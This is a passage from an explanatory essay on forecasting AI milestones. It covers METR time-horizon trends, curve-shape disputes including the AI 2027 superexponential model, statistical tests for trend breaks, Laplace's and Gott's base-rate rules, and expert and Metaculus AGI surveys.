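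The reanalysis's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, was less well supported. METR reads the 80% point off its fitted curve. The reanalysis instead averaged over tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty, and the hard ones lowered the average success rate. But METR's curve is fitted to all those tasks together, so its staff argued that it already reflects most of the variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Much of the disagreement seems to come from tasks whose lengths METR only estimated, since errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty. By the reanalysis's own figures, the dispute shifts forecast dates at 80% success by about one to two years.

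### A plateau that didn't arrive on time

An S-curve is hard to detect early. On a logistic curve, the percentage shortfall from the exponential it first followed equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. When the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect with intervals as wide as METR's. At half the ceiling, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind.

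Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that AI had already reached the halfway point of an S-curve. They fitted the curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Its inflection point, after which the horizon grows by fewer minutes each month, was 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

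This test favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same 15 points they had used for the fit, and the S-curve has one more adjustable number. They also fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 160-minute horizon counts for more than a hundredfold error on GPT-2, so the latest few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the test is in-sample and the comparison is not rigorous. They say that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

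Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in steps, which companies began training into models in 2024. In this model, reasoning took off just as gains from the basic language model were flattening, so the product of the two looked like one long exponential. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. Without another advance of similar importance to reasoning, growth eventually levels off.

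Later measurements count against the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks used in the fit, which puts the ceiling below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks, so it was already roughly at the ceiling. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures come from the enlarged task suite, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about half, but a change of that size is too small to reconcile them with a five-hour ceiling.

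The two-part model is harder to judge. Horizons in spring 2026 were higher than both the model and METR's seven-month trend implied. Mythos Preview reached roughly the horizon in spring that Cotra had calculated the trend would give by the end of the year. The model predicted a bend after that, but by then the best models had passed 16 hours, above which METR's suite gives no reliable values. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly". That does not look like a plateau, though one could still start at a higher level. Whether another advance on the scale of reasoning will come is, as Ge and colleagues say, a question for people who know the technology, since the curve contains no information about it.

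### The dispute over built-in acceleration

The best-known argument about curve shapes is about the timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its two methods extended METR's trend to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does everything a company's best programmers do, faster and more cheaply. This method gave a little under half its weight to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The curve started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and the first doubling took 4.5 months.

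The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years from any starting point. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal made this the main point of a long critique. One reader had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

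The accelerating curve also masks disagreement about the target. One of the model's forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, and another, Lifland, put it at ten years. With steady doublings of 4.5 months, those targets are 45 and 73 months from the start. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they are 29 and 37 months away. The gap shrinks from more than two years to eight months because the later doublings are so short. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the acceleration parameter, yet the model fixed it at exactly 10% in every simulation. It also fixed the starting horizon, even though METR had published error bars for it.

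Titotal also objected that the evidence for a recent speed-up came from a handful of models, and that even a real speed-up would not favour this curve over the many others that accelerate, or over a one-time switch to a faster exponential. Titotal found the written case for acceleration weak, and thought one argument supported the opposite conclusion. The authors had said that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to, and that this made the trend steeper than it looked. But shrinking delays bring recent release dates closer together, so progress inside the companies would have been slower than the chart suggests.

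The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a reply later that year. It corrected the errors that titotal and another critic had found and made other improvements, which together moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project agreed that many different curves fit the data, but denied that this made the model bad, arguing that people have to plan around some view of AI timelines and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. It conceded nothing on acceleration and said it should have given it more weight.

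Their reasons are conceptual. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which a steady exponential can't reach in finite time. They also think that long projects depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes in one's own work. An AI that has mastered these for a one-year project would need little more for a ten-year one. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* similarly argues that once AI can do weeks of real work, slight modifications may be enough for it to do years of work.

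Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves no more than about 5% of the weight. He considers it fairly likely that growth will accelerate once AI speeds up AI research, but he objects to inferring that acceleration from the data of 2024 and 2025. The models from those years were the first trained heavily by reinforcement learning, and companies could increase the computation for it very quickly because they had started from so little. Once it costs as much as the older kinds of training, it can only grow as fast as they do. The recent acceleration would then be temporary, and extrapolating it would give a bad forecast.

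He also expects a plain exponential for a theoretical reason. If a task takes twice as long, the AI gets feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice the computation. Computation has grown exponentially, so horizons should too. He doubts that general skills change this, because a ten-million-year project requires someone to combine the results of ten projects of a million years each, which is extra work. He also doesn't accept the infinite horizon, because any real system has some chance of error, and a system that is 99% reliable on million-year tasks will be less reliable on tasks ten times as long.

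One of the *AI 2027* forecasters answered that he mostly agreed about the data and had never relied on them much for the superexponential option. He described the disagreement, which was over how hard the later doublings would be, as mainly a difference in intuitions. That seems right, so the most influential number in the model was closer to an expert opinion than to a measurement. The same is true of the parameter in the group's newer model that sets how much easier each doubling gets. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing it from 0.92 to 1, which removes the acceleration, moves the model's forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) also criticized this sensitivity and added that there is little data to set the parameter with.

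As an alternative, Hilton offers the rule of thumb that a forecast should look as far back as it looks ahead, so a five-year forecast should extend the trend of the past five years. In the random-walk formula this sets m equal to τ, so the slope never contributes more than half of the variance. METR's doubling time since 2023 of 131 days puts the 2,000-hour target about two years away, which roughly matches the length of the period over which that doubling time was measured.

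Hilton has pointed out that mathematics may be a counterexample to his position. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the problems AI could solve had been growing about tenfold a year in human working time, from seconds for school arithmetic to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. From that trend he expected AI to solve a Millennium Problem in perhaps 2028, but it happened much sooner. If the human working time of solvable problems really has outrun the exponential, computation may still produce steady progress on some scale natural to AI, while human working time stretches relative to that scale. Hilton would count this as substantial evidence against his argument. But a celebrated solution is a selected case, because nobody announces the problems on which AI failed, and estimating a time horizon requires a success rate over a whole set of tasks. He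 has asked for a careful study that accounts for this selection.

### Nobody knows the target

The remaining term in the formula, H\*, has the weakest evidence behind it. METR originally chose one month, or 167 working hours. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts the reasons: an AI that outperforms most experts given a month could write large applications and make scientific discoveries, and new employees take about a month to become useful. These are reasonable grounds for a round number, but they don't show that companies could first replace a programmer at 167 hours rather than at 50 or 5,000.

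A comparison with people doesn't give a better figure. By METR's definition, the people it tested had a horizon of about an hour because they tended to give up on longer tasks, even though people with a job and a salary work on projects for years.

Forecasters therefore guess, and their ranges are very wide. One *AI 2027* forecaster's 80% range for the horizon of a superhuman coder ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. That is eight doublings, or 29 months at the fast pace and 56 at the slow one. Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years because he doubted that METR's tasks represent real work. He allowed that an AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on those tasks to manage a few months of real work in a company. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google raise the same concern. If the gap between test tasks and real work is also widening, as he argues, H\* is rising while the models' horizons grow.

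If the target's range of 16 to 4,000 hours follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 3.1 doublings, compared with 1.1 doublings for the trend at two years in the random-walk example. Adding the variances gives a combined standard deviation of 3.3 doublings, with the unknown target responsible for almost 90% of the variance. Halving the error in the trend would therefore narrow the forecast by only about 4%. Uncertainty about the target is usually the largest source of error for a milestone defined as replacing people, but it disappears for a milestone defined as a score, such as a 2,000-hour horizon on a stated set of tasks.

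The target may not be a single number. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could carry out a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a colleague, while most projects that last for months require collaboration. Given the same three-year horizon, one company could reasonably replace its staff while another kept them on to supervise.

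## When the trend itself shifts

The date formula needs one doubling time, but the estimate depends on how far back the data go. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates for the same measure. The last column below applies each to the earlier example, in which the best model has a 40-hour horizon and the milestone requires 2,000 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Time to 2,000 hours |
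|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (old tasks) | 36 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 24 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | not given | 16 months |

The choice of window moves the date by 20 months. The intervals describe how much each estimate would vary with a fresh set of tasks, not how much it depends on the window. The interval for 2023 onwards excludes the estimates on either side of it. METR corrected its curve fitting in March, but this makes little difference here. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure since 2023 as about 129 days.

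### How much of the past to keep

Fitting a trend to a shorter window excludes periods whose conditions may have ended, but it leaves only a handful of models to fit. When METR first suggested in 2025 that growth had sped up the year before, only six data points supported the idea, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update.

Even when a forecaster knows that a structural break has happened, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates the series, keeping some data from before the break can improve the forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed this in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Older data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also reduce its variance, which can more than offset the bias.

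The random walk from the previous section shows when. Suppose there are m₁ quarterly steps before the break and m₂ after it, that the break changed growth by δ doublings a quarter, and that the shocks have standard deviation K. Averaging all the steps gives an estimate with a bias of δ × m₁/(m₁ + m₂) and a variance of K²/(m₁ + m₂). Averaging only the later steps gives no bias and a variance of K²/m₂. Adding the squared bias to the variance and comparing the two, the long window is better when

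δ² < K² × (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

This example again uses K = 0.3, with three years of data before the break and growth of 0.5 doublings a quarter over that period. If growth jumps to 1.0, the short window is better after one quarter. If it rises only to 0.6, the long window stays better for nine years. A forecaster therefore does better to ignore a small break for a long time, even when they know it happened.

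Forecasters rarely know whether a trend has shifted. One quarter after growth doubles, they have seen a single step of 1.0 where they expected 0.5, and chance alone would produce a surprise that large about one quarter in ten. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure seems to exist for choosing how much past data to use. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that letting the data choose the window added almost no forecast error when there was no break. When there was one, it cut the error, measured relative to that of the full sample, by at least 0.28. But these methods come from economics, where series are usually much longer than METR's January trend, which includes 11 record-setting models measured on the new tasks.

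### Searching for a break

To test for a break, an analyst fits a straight line to the data, then a line that can bend at some date. The bent line always fits at least as well, so the analyst must judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If the analyst chose the date beforehand, for a reason outside the data, an ordinary test can limit the false alarm rate to 5%.

Usually, though, the analyst tries many dates and keeps the best. Ten independent tries, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 40% chance of at least one. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it stays above 5% unless the analyst requires a bigger improvement.

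*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, includes a check of this kind. It describes a detector that searches for the best break date and raises an alarm if growth afterwards is faster by a set factor. On simulated scores with no acceleration, the detector raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. On the real scores, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold. The paper recommends using the detector to flag possible accelerations and seeking other evidence before accepting them.

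Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the same break in more detail. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted a line with one bend at each of 5,000 possible dates and chose the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. The headline figure is a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes give 85%.

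To test how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted both lines each time. The 90% interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. So it looks fairly certain that progress accelerated, but less certain when and by how much.

Epoch AI also compared the lines using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every adjustable number, so lower is better. The bent line scored 3.4 points lower, and it also had the lower score in about 80% of the redrawn datasets. However, Epoch AI counted the break date as one adjustable number, and a search over 5,000 dates arguably gives more freedom to fit noise than one number would. With 17 data points, each adjustable number adds 2.8 points, so counting the date as two would shrink the bent line's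 lead to about 0.6 points, which is close to a tie.

The underlying scores also rise less evenly than the bent line suggests. By Epoch AI's figures, the record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, then by 15 points in the eight months to OpenAI's o1 and by 12 in the next 11 months. GPT-4's score has an uncertainty interval 18 points wide, so the record may not have been nearly flat in those first 13 months. But a jump followed by steady growth would have different implications from a change of slope, and the bent line can't represent a jump.

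Epoch AI used a harder test in its April 2026 report on acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, measured how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On three of its four measures, a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. That may show a limit to the speed-up, or it may only reflect how little data this series has from before reasoning models, about a year.

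METR's series also has a break, but analysts date it differently. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the change in February or March of that year. It also re-estimates the date thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median estimate was late April 2024, but 5% of the estimates fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

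Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that two measures speeding up in the same year don't necessarily confirm each other, because people design and choose benchmarks with current models in mind, and the same distortion could affect both. This weakens the agreement as evidence but doesn't explain why a distortion would have begun in 2024.

### One step or a new slope

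Several things changed at nearly the same time in 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September. Companies were putting more reinforcement learning into training and spending more on inference, the computation a model uses while it answers. Epoch AI says these changes are too closely correlated to separate cleanly.

The timing seems to be evidence against reasoning models as the cause of the faster trend, since the estimated break comes about five months before o1-preview. The blogger noticed this and also found several non-reasoning models already on the faster trend. Some readers replied that developers could have used reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models, and suspected it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that was unusually good at programming.

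The early date could also result from fitting a bent line, which has to be continuous and so can only approximate a sudden jump by steepening before it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If reasoning had also brought an immediate jump of about 3.3 points in September 2024, the two lines would cross five months earlier, in April. So if reasoning models were the cause, this method should find a break in roughly April.

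The cause of a shift determines what happens next. If a new technique raises every later model's capability by the same amount, the milestone comes sooner but growth continues at the old rate. If the technique can keep improving, the faster rate continues. In an intermediate case, growth stays fast only while companies scale up the technique from a small base.

Hilton's argument puts reinforcement learning in this in-between group. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar case and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The gain from the faster period would remain after the slowdown. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every seven, they end up about ten times longer, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old pace. In the 2,000-hour example, if the fast pace of 3.6 months lasts one more year and then gives way to seven months, the milestone is 28 months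 away. It is 20 months away if the fast pace continues and 40 if it has already ended.

The ECI shows no such slowdown so far. Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line, based on figures published two years after that date.

New breaks are even harder to recognise while they are happening. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. He listed four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make longer tasks easy, and AI that was already speeding up research. He favoured the first two and thought one model should hardly move the trend. One of his tests was whether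 Mythos would reach a horizon of about six hours at 80% success, but the METR chart that Naam reproduces puts it at four hours. METR later found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, which suggests that Todd was still right to ask whether progress was accelerating.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

If nobody understands why a trend exists, its age is still some evidence about its future. In May 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommended a rule called Lindy's Law, by which a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a precise version in 1993:

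P(the trend outlasts x times its present age) = 1/(1 + x)

The derivation assumes only that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. The fraction of that life already over, f, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the remaining life is (1 − f)/f times the present age. The remaining life exceeds x times the present age when f is below 1/(1 + x), which has a probability of 1/(1 + x).

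At x = 1 the probability is 50%, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite because very long lives remain too likely. The popular wording "on average" is therefore misleading. The essay dates AI's current trend to 2019 and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The formula gives the same figure for a seven-year-old trend, since 1 − 1/(1 + 2/7) ≈ 22%.

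The faster growth that began in April 2024 was 31 months old in November 2026. By Gott's formula it has a 50% chance of lasting until about June 2029. Its chance of lasting the 20 months needed to reach 2,000 hours is 31/(31 + 20), or 61%. Other starting dates give quite different answers:

| Start of the trend | Age in November 2026 | Lasts 20 more months | Lasts to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
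| February 2019, GPT-2 | 93 months | 82% | 65% |
| April 2024, Epoch AI's break | 31 months | 61% | 39% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 26 months | 57% | 35% |
| October 2025, change at Anthropic | 13 months | 39% | 21% |

The formula doesn't determine which row to use. Someone who thinks of progress in AI as a single trend would use the first, and someone who treats each acceleration as a new trend would use one of the others. The essay describes its own start date as somewhat arbitrary. The assumption of a random arrival is also doubtful, because people tend to examine a trend just after a striking development.

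Another objection is that forecasters know more about a trend than its age, which is all Gott's formula uses. Under the formula, the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next month. The chance is about 3% for a trend 31 months old and half that at 62 months. But spending on chips and power can't keep multiplying forever, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts that scaling beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If so, the risk of a slowdown rises with time. The essay accepts that understanding the process is better and offers the formula only as a default, mainly in response to people who predict a plateau without modelling one.

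The essay's examples are wrong forecasts, made year after year, that declining birth rates or the growth of solar power were about to level off. Ge and colleagues' S-curve is first on the list. These examples were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. The essay also describes the airspeed record, which did level off after three or four successive generations of engine.

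The rule has a more basic limitation for dating a milestone. It estimates when a trend will change, but not whether the change will be a slowdown, which would delay the milestone, or another acceleration, which would bring it forward.

### Forecasting with more than one trend

Averaging forecasts from several windows avoids having to pick one. Econometricians have shown that, for a random walk with breaks, averaging gives smaller errors than a single window unless the breaks are very small, and it doesn't require knowing when the breaks happened. METR's three doubling times correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. The average is 2.9, or one doubling every 125 days. Averaging the doubling times themselves would give 139 days, but averaging the growth rates is correct for predicting the horizon on a given date.

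Another option is to use all the data but give recent observations more weight. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* suggests averaging several versions in which each observation gets between 96% and 99% of the weight of the next. These weights decline far too slowly for AI, since even the 96% version would give the oldest of 17 record-setting models about half the weight of the newest.

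The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have emphasised correcting quickly after a miss. In the simplest version, the forecaster adds the latest error to every future forecast. If a model's horizon is twice the predicted length, all later predictions double, and the predicted milestone date moves earlier by one doubling time. This correction is exactly right if the trend has made a one-off jump. If the slope has changed, the correction is too small and the next forecast will miss in the same direction, which is a useful sign of the change. The method also adjusts fully for any noise in the latest result.

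A forecaster can keep the competing explanations separate and give each a weight. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* weights two accelerating curves at 50% each and gets a mean date of about April 2031 for a horizon of 125 years at 80% success. The mean is a reasonable summary because the two curves give similar dates.

The old and new growth rates give dates 20 months apart. Suppose a forecaster sees a 55% chance that the fast trend continues, reaching 2,000 hours in 20 months, and a 45% chance that growth immediately returns to the slow trend, which takes 40 months. Suppose also that each date follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 months for the fast trend and 5 for the slow one. The second column of results swaps the weights.

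| | 55% fast, 45% slow | 45% fast, 55% slow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29 months | 31 months |
| Median | 24 months | 33 months |
| Chance of arrival by month 30 | 56% | 46% |

With the first set of weights, the mean of 29 months falls in the gap between the two humps, and the milestone has only about a 4% chance of arriving within three months of it. Forecasters who choose a date midway between the two trends get about the same result. Shifting ten percentage points of weight from one trend to the other delays the median by nine months, although most people would regard 55% and 45% as nearly the same opinion.

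The narrow bell curves exaggerate this. With errors as wide as those in the random-walk example, the gap partly fills in, and the same shift moves the median by about three months. Either way, publishing the weights and the date under each trend is more informative than publishing a single date.

The forecaster can also update the weights on the two trends as evidence arrives. The fast trend predicts 0.83 doublings a quarter and the slow one 0.43. If shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and growth stays exactly on the fast trend for a year, the odds in favour of that trend rise by a factor of about 38, which raises its probability from 55% to 98%. This update requires reliable measurements of horizons well above 16 hours, which METR's January tasks cannot provide.

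## Base rates and expert judgement

The methods so far need a series of measurements and some idea of which value counts as the milestone. For the most ambitious milestones, such as AI that can do any job, that value is mostly guesswork. One alternative starts from the fact that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI without success since about 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.

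### Seventy years without success

Laplace's rule of succession turns this fact into a probability. Suppose every year has the same chance p of success, nobody knows p, and at the outset every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + k failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k more failures follow the n that have already happened, which is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The rest is the chance of success:

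P(success within k more years) = k/(n + k + 1)

After 70 years without human-level AI, the chance of achieving it in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, in 2097. Gott's formula gives almost the same result if the absence of human-level AI is treated as a trend that has lasted 70 years.

The weak point of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Based on the nine years of failure before his prediction, the rule would have given him a 67% chance of being right.

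Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, replaced this assumption with one based on history. He looked at comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build and famous mathematical conjectures, and asked how likely such an effort is to succeed in its first year. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes

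P(success within k more years) = k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson favoured values around 1/300.

| Chance in the first year | Next ten years, from 2026 | Simon's 20 years, from 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 2% |

The new starting point greatly changes Simon's prediction. It also makes the 70 years of failure much less informative, because they only lower the chance for the next year from 1/300 to 1/370.

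The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Using months instead of years hardly changes Laplace's figure, which rises from 12.3% to 12.5%. But if each unit of research work is a trial, and the number of researchers has grown by 10% a year and continues to, researchers will do 1.6 times as much work in the next ten years as in all the years since 1956. Laplace's rule then gives 61%. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total work done so far, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year, and the probability is again about 12%. Davidson tried calendar years, research effort measured in percentage increases, and training compute. The last two gave higher probabilities because both inputs were growing unusually fast. His central estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036.

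These formulas use no evidence except the lack of success. In 2021 Laplace's rule gave 13% for the following ten years, and the five years since then have slightly lowered its estimate, even though AI systems improved enormously over that time. Forecasters have to account for that progress separately, usually by multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the milestone were near than if it weren't. Laplace's odds for the next ten years are 10 to 71. If recent progress is five times as likely if human-level AI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't, the odds become 50 to 71, a probability of 41%. With Davidson's starting value of 1/300, the same factor raises the probability from 3% to 12%. A factor of 20 would give 74% and 35%. The factor has to come from somebody's judgement, because nobody has ever observed the arrival of human-level AI.

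### Asking the experts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The latest survey, reported in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had 1,580 respondents. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results until September 2026.

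The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2042. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its latest AGI forecasts, from the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, are in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional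 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047 on the same condition.

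Metaculus is a website where volunteers enter probability distributions and can revise them at any time. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass several tests, including a two-hour adversarial conversation and, given suitable robotics, assembling a model car from instructions. An easier question, on "weakly general AI", has no robotics requirement. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even where the question includes robotics. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for the harder question, about two years later than the 2030 date implied by the 2025 estimate.

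| Forecast | Asked | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Set of tests including robotics | October 2032 |
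| Metaculus | July 2026 | Easier set of tests | August 2028 |

Harder milestones should come later, but these dates don't follow that order. The AI researchers' "every task" includes physical work, yet their date is earlier than the LEAP experts' date for non-physical work alone. The LEAP experts had also seen 16 more months of progress.

### Why the dates are decades apart

The AI Impacts surveys show how much of this is due to wording, because each respondent saw only one version of the question. One half gave the year by which a milestone would have a stated probability (10%, 50% or 90%). The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a stated number of years. Separately, some respondents answered about tasks and others about occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from the 2023 survey:

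| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For the same milestone, people asked for a date put the 50% point 20 years away, while people asked for a probability put it 40 years away. That difference is about as large as the survey's shift from 2061 to 2042. The effect also appears for narrower milestones, such as automating the work of a shop assistant. AI Impacts combines the two versions into one result, so its headline date depends partly on how many people answered each version.

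The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 56 years in the latest survey. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain it, because AI Impacts defines the occupations milestone as the point at which machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses them. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2042 should therefore expect them to be capable of every occupation at about the same time. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents picture separate exercises when they read "tasks", and a colleague with judgement and responsibilities when they read "occupations". Adamczewski found that the tasks date gets far more coverage than the occupations date.

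A looser definition leads to earlier forecasts. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small, but two-thirds of the respondents are very unlikely to have given these answers about a system that beats top professionals in every office job.

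Conditions attached to the question also shift the dates. LEAP's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree on AGI before 2100. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 50% of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. These figures are approximate because they treat the median answers as one person's forecast. The AI Impacts dates assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). A war over Taiwan's chip factories might therefore delay the milestone without showing that the respondents were wrong.

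Forecasts also depend on who answers. With a 10% response rate, people with strong views about AI could easily dominate a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project tries to prevent this by leaving the topic out of the invitation, paying respondents and sending many reminders. The project can't easily correct gaps in its invitation list, though. The leading AI companies publish less at the six venues than they used to, so the sample probably contains too few of their researchers, who know the newest systems best but also have a financial stake in them. On Metaculus, forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who spend a lot of time on AGI questions probably expect AGI sooner than most.

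### Starting from history or from causes

These differences come from a dispute about method. Some forecasters start with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and adjust it slightly for the present case. Others start with the causes of AI progress and work out what they should produce.

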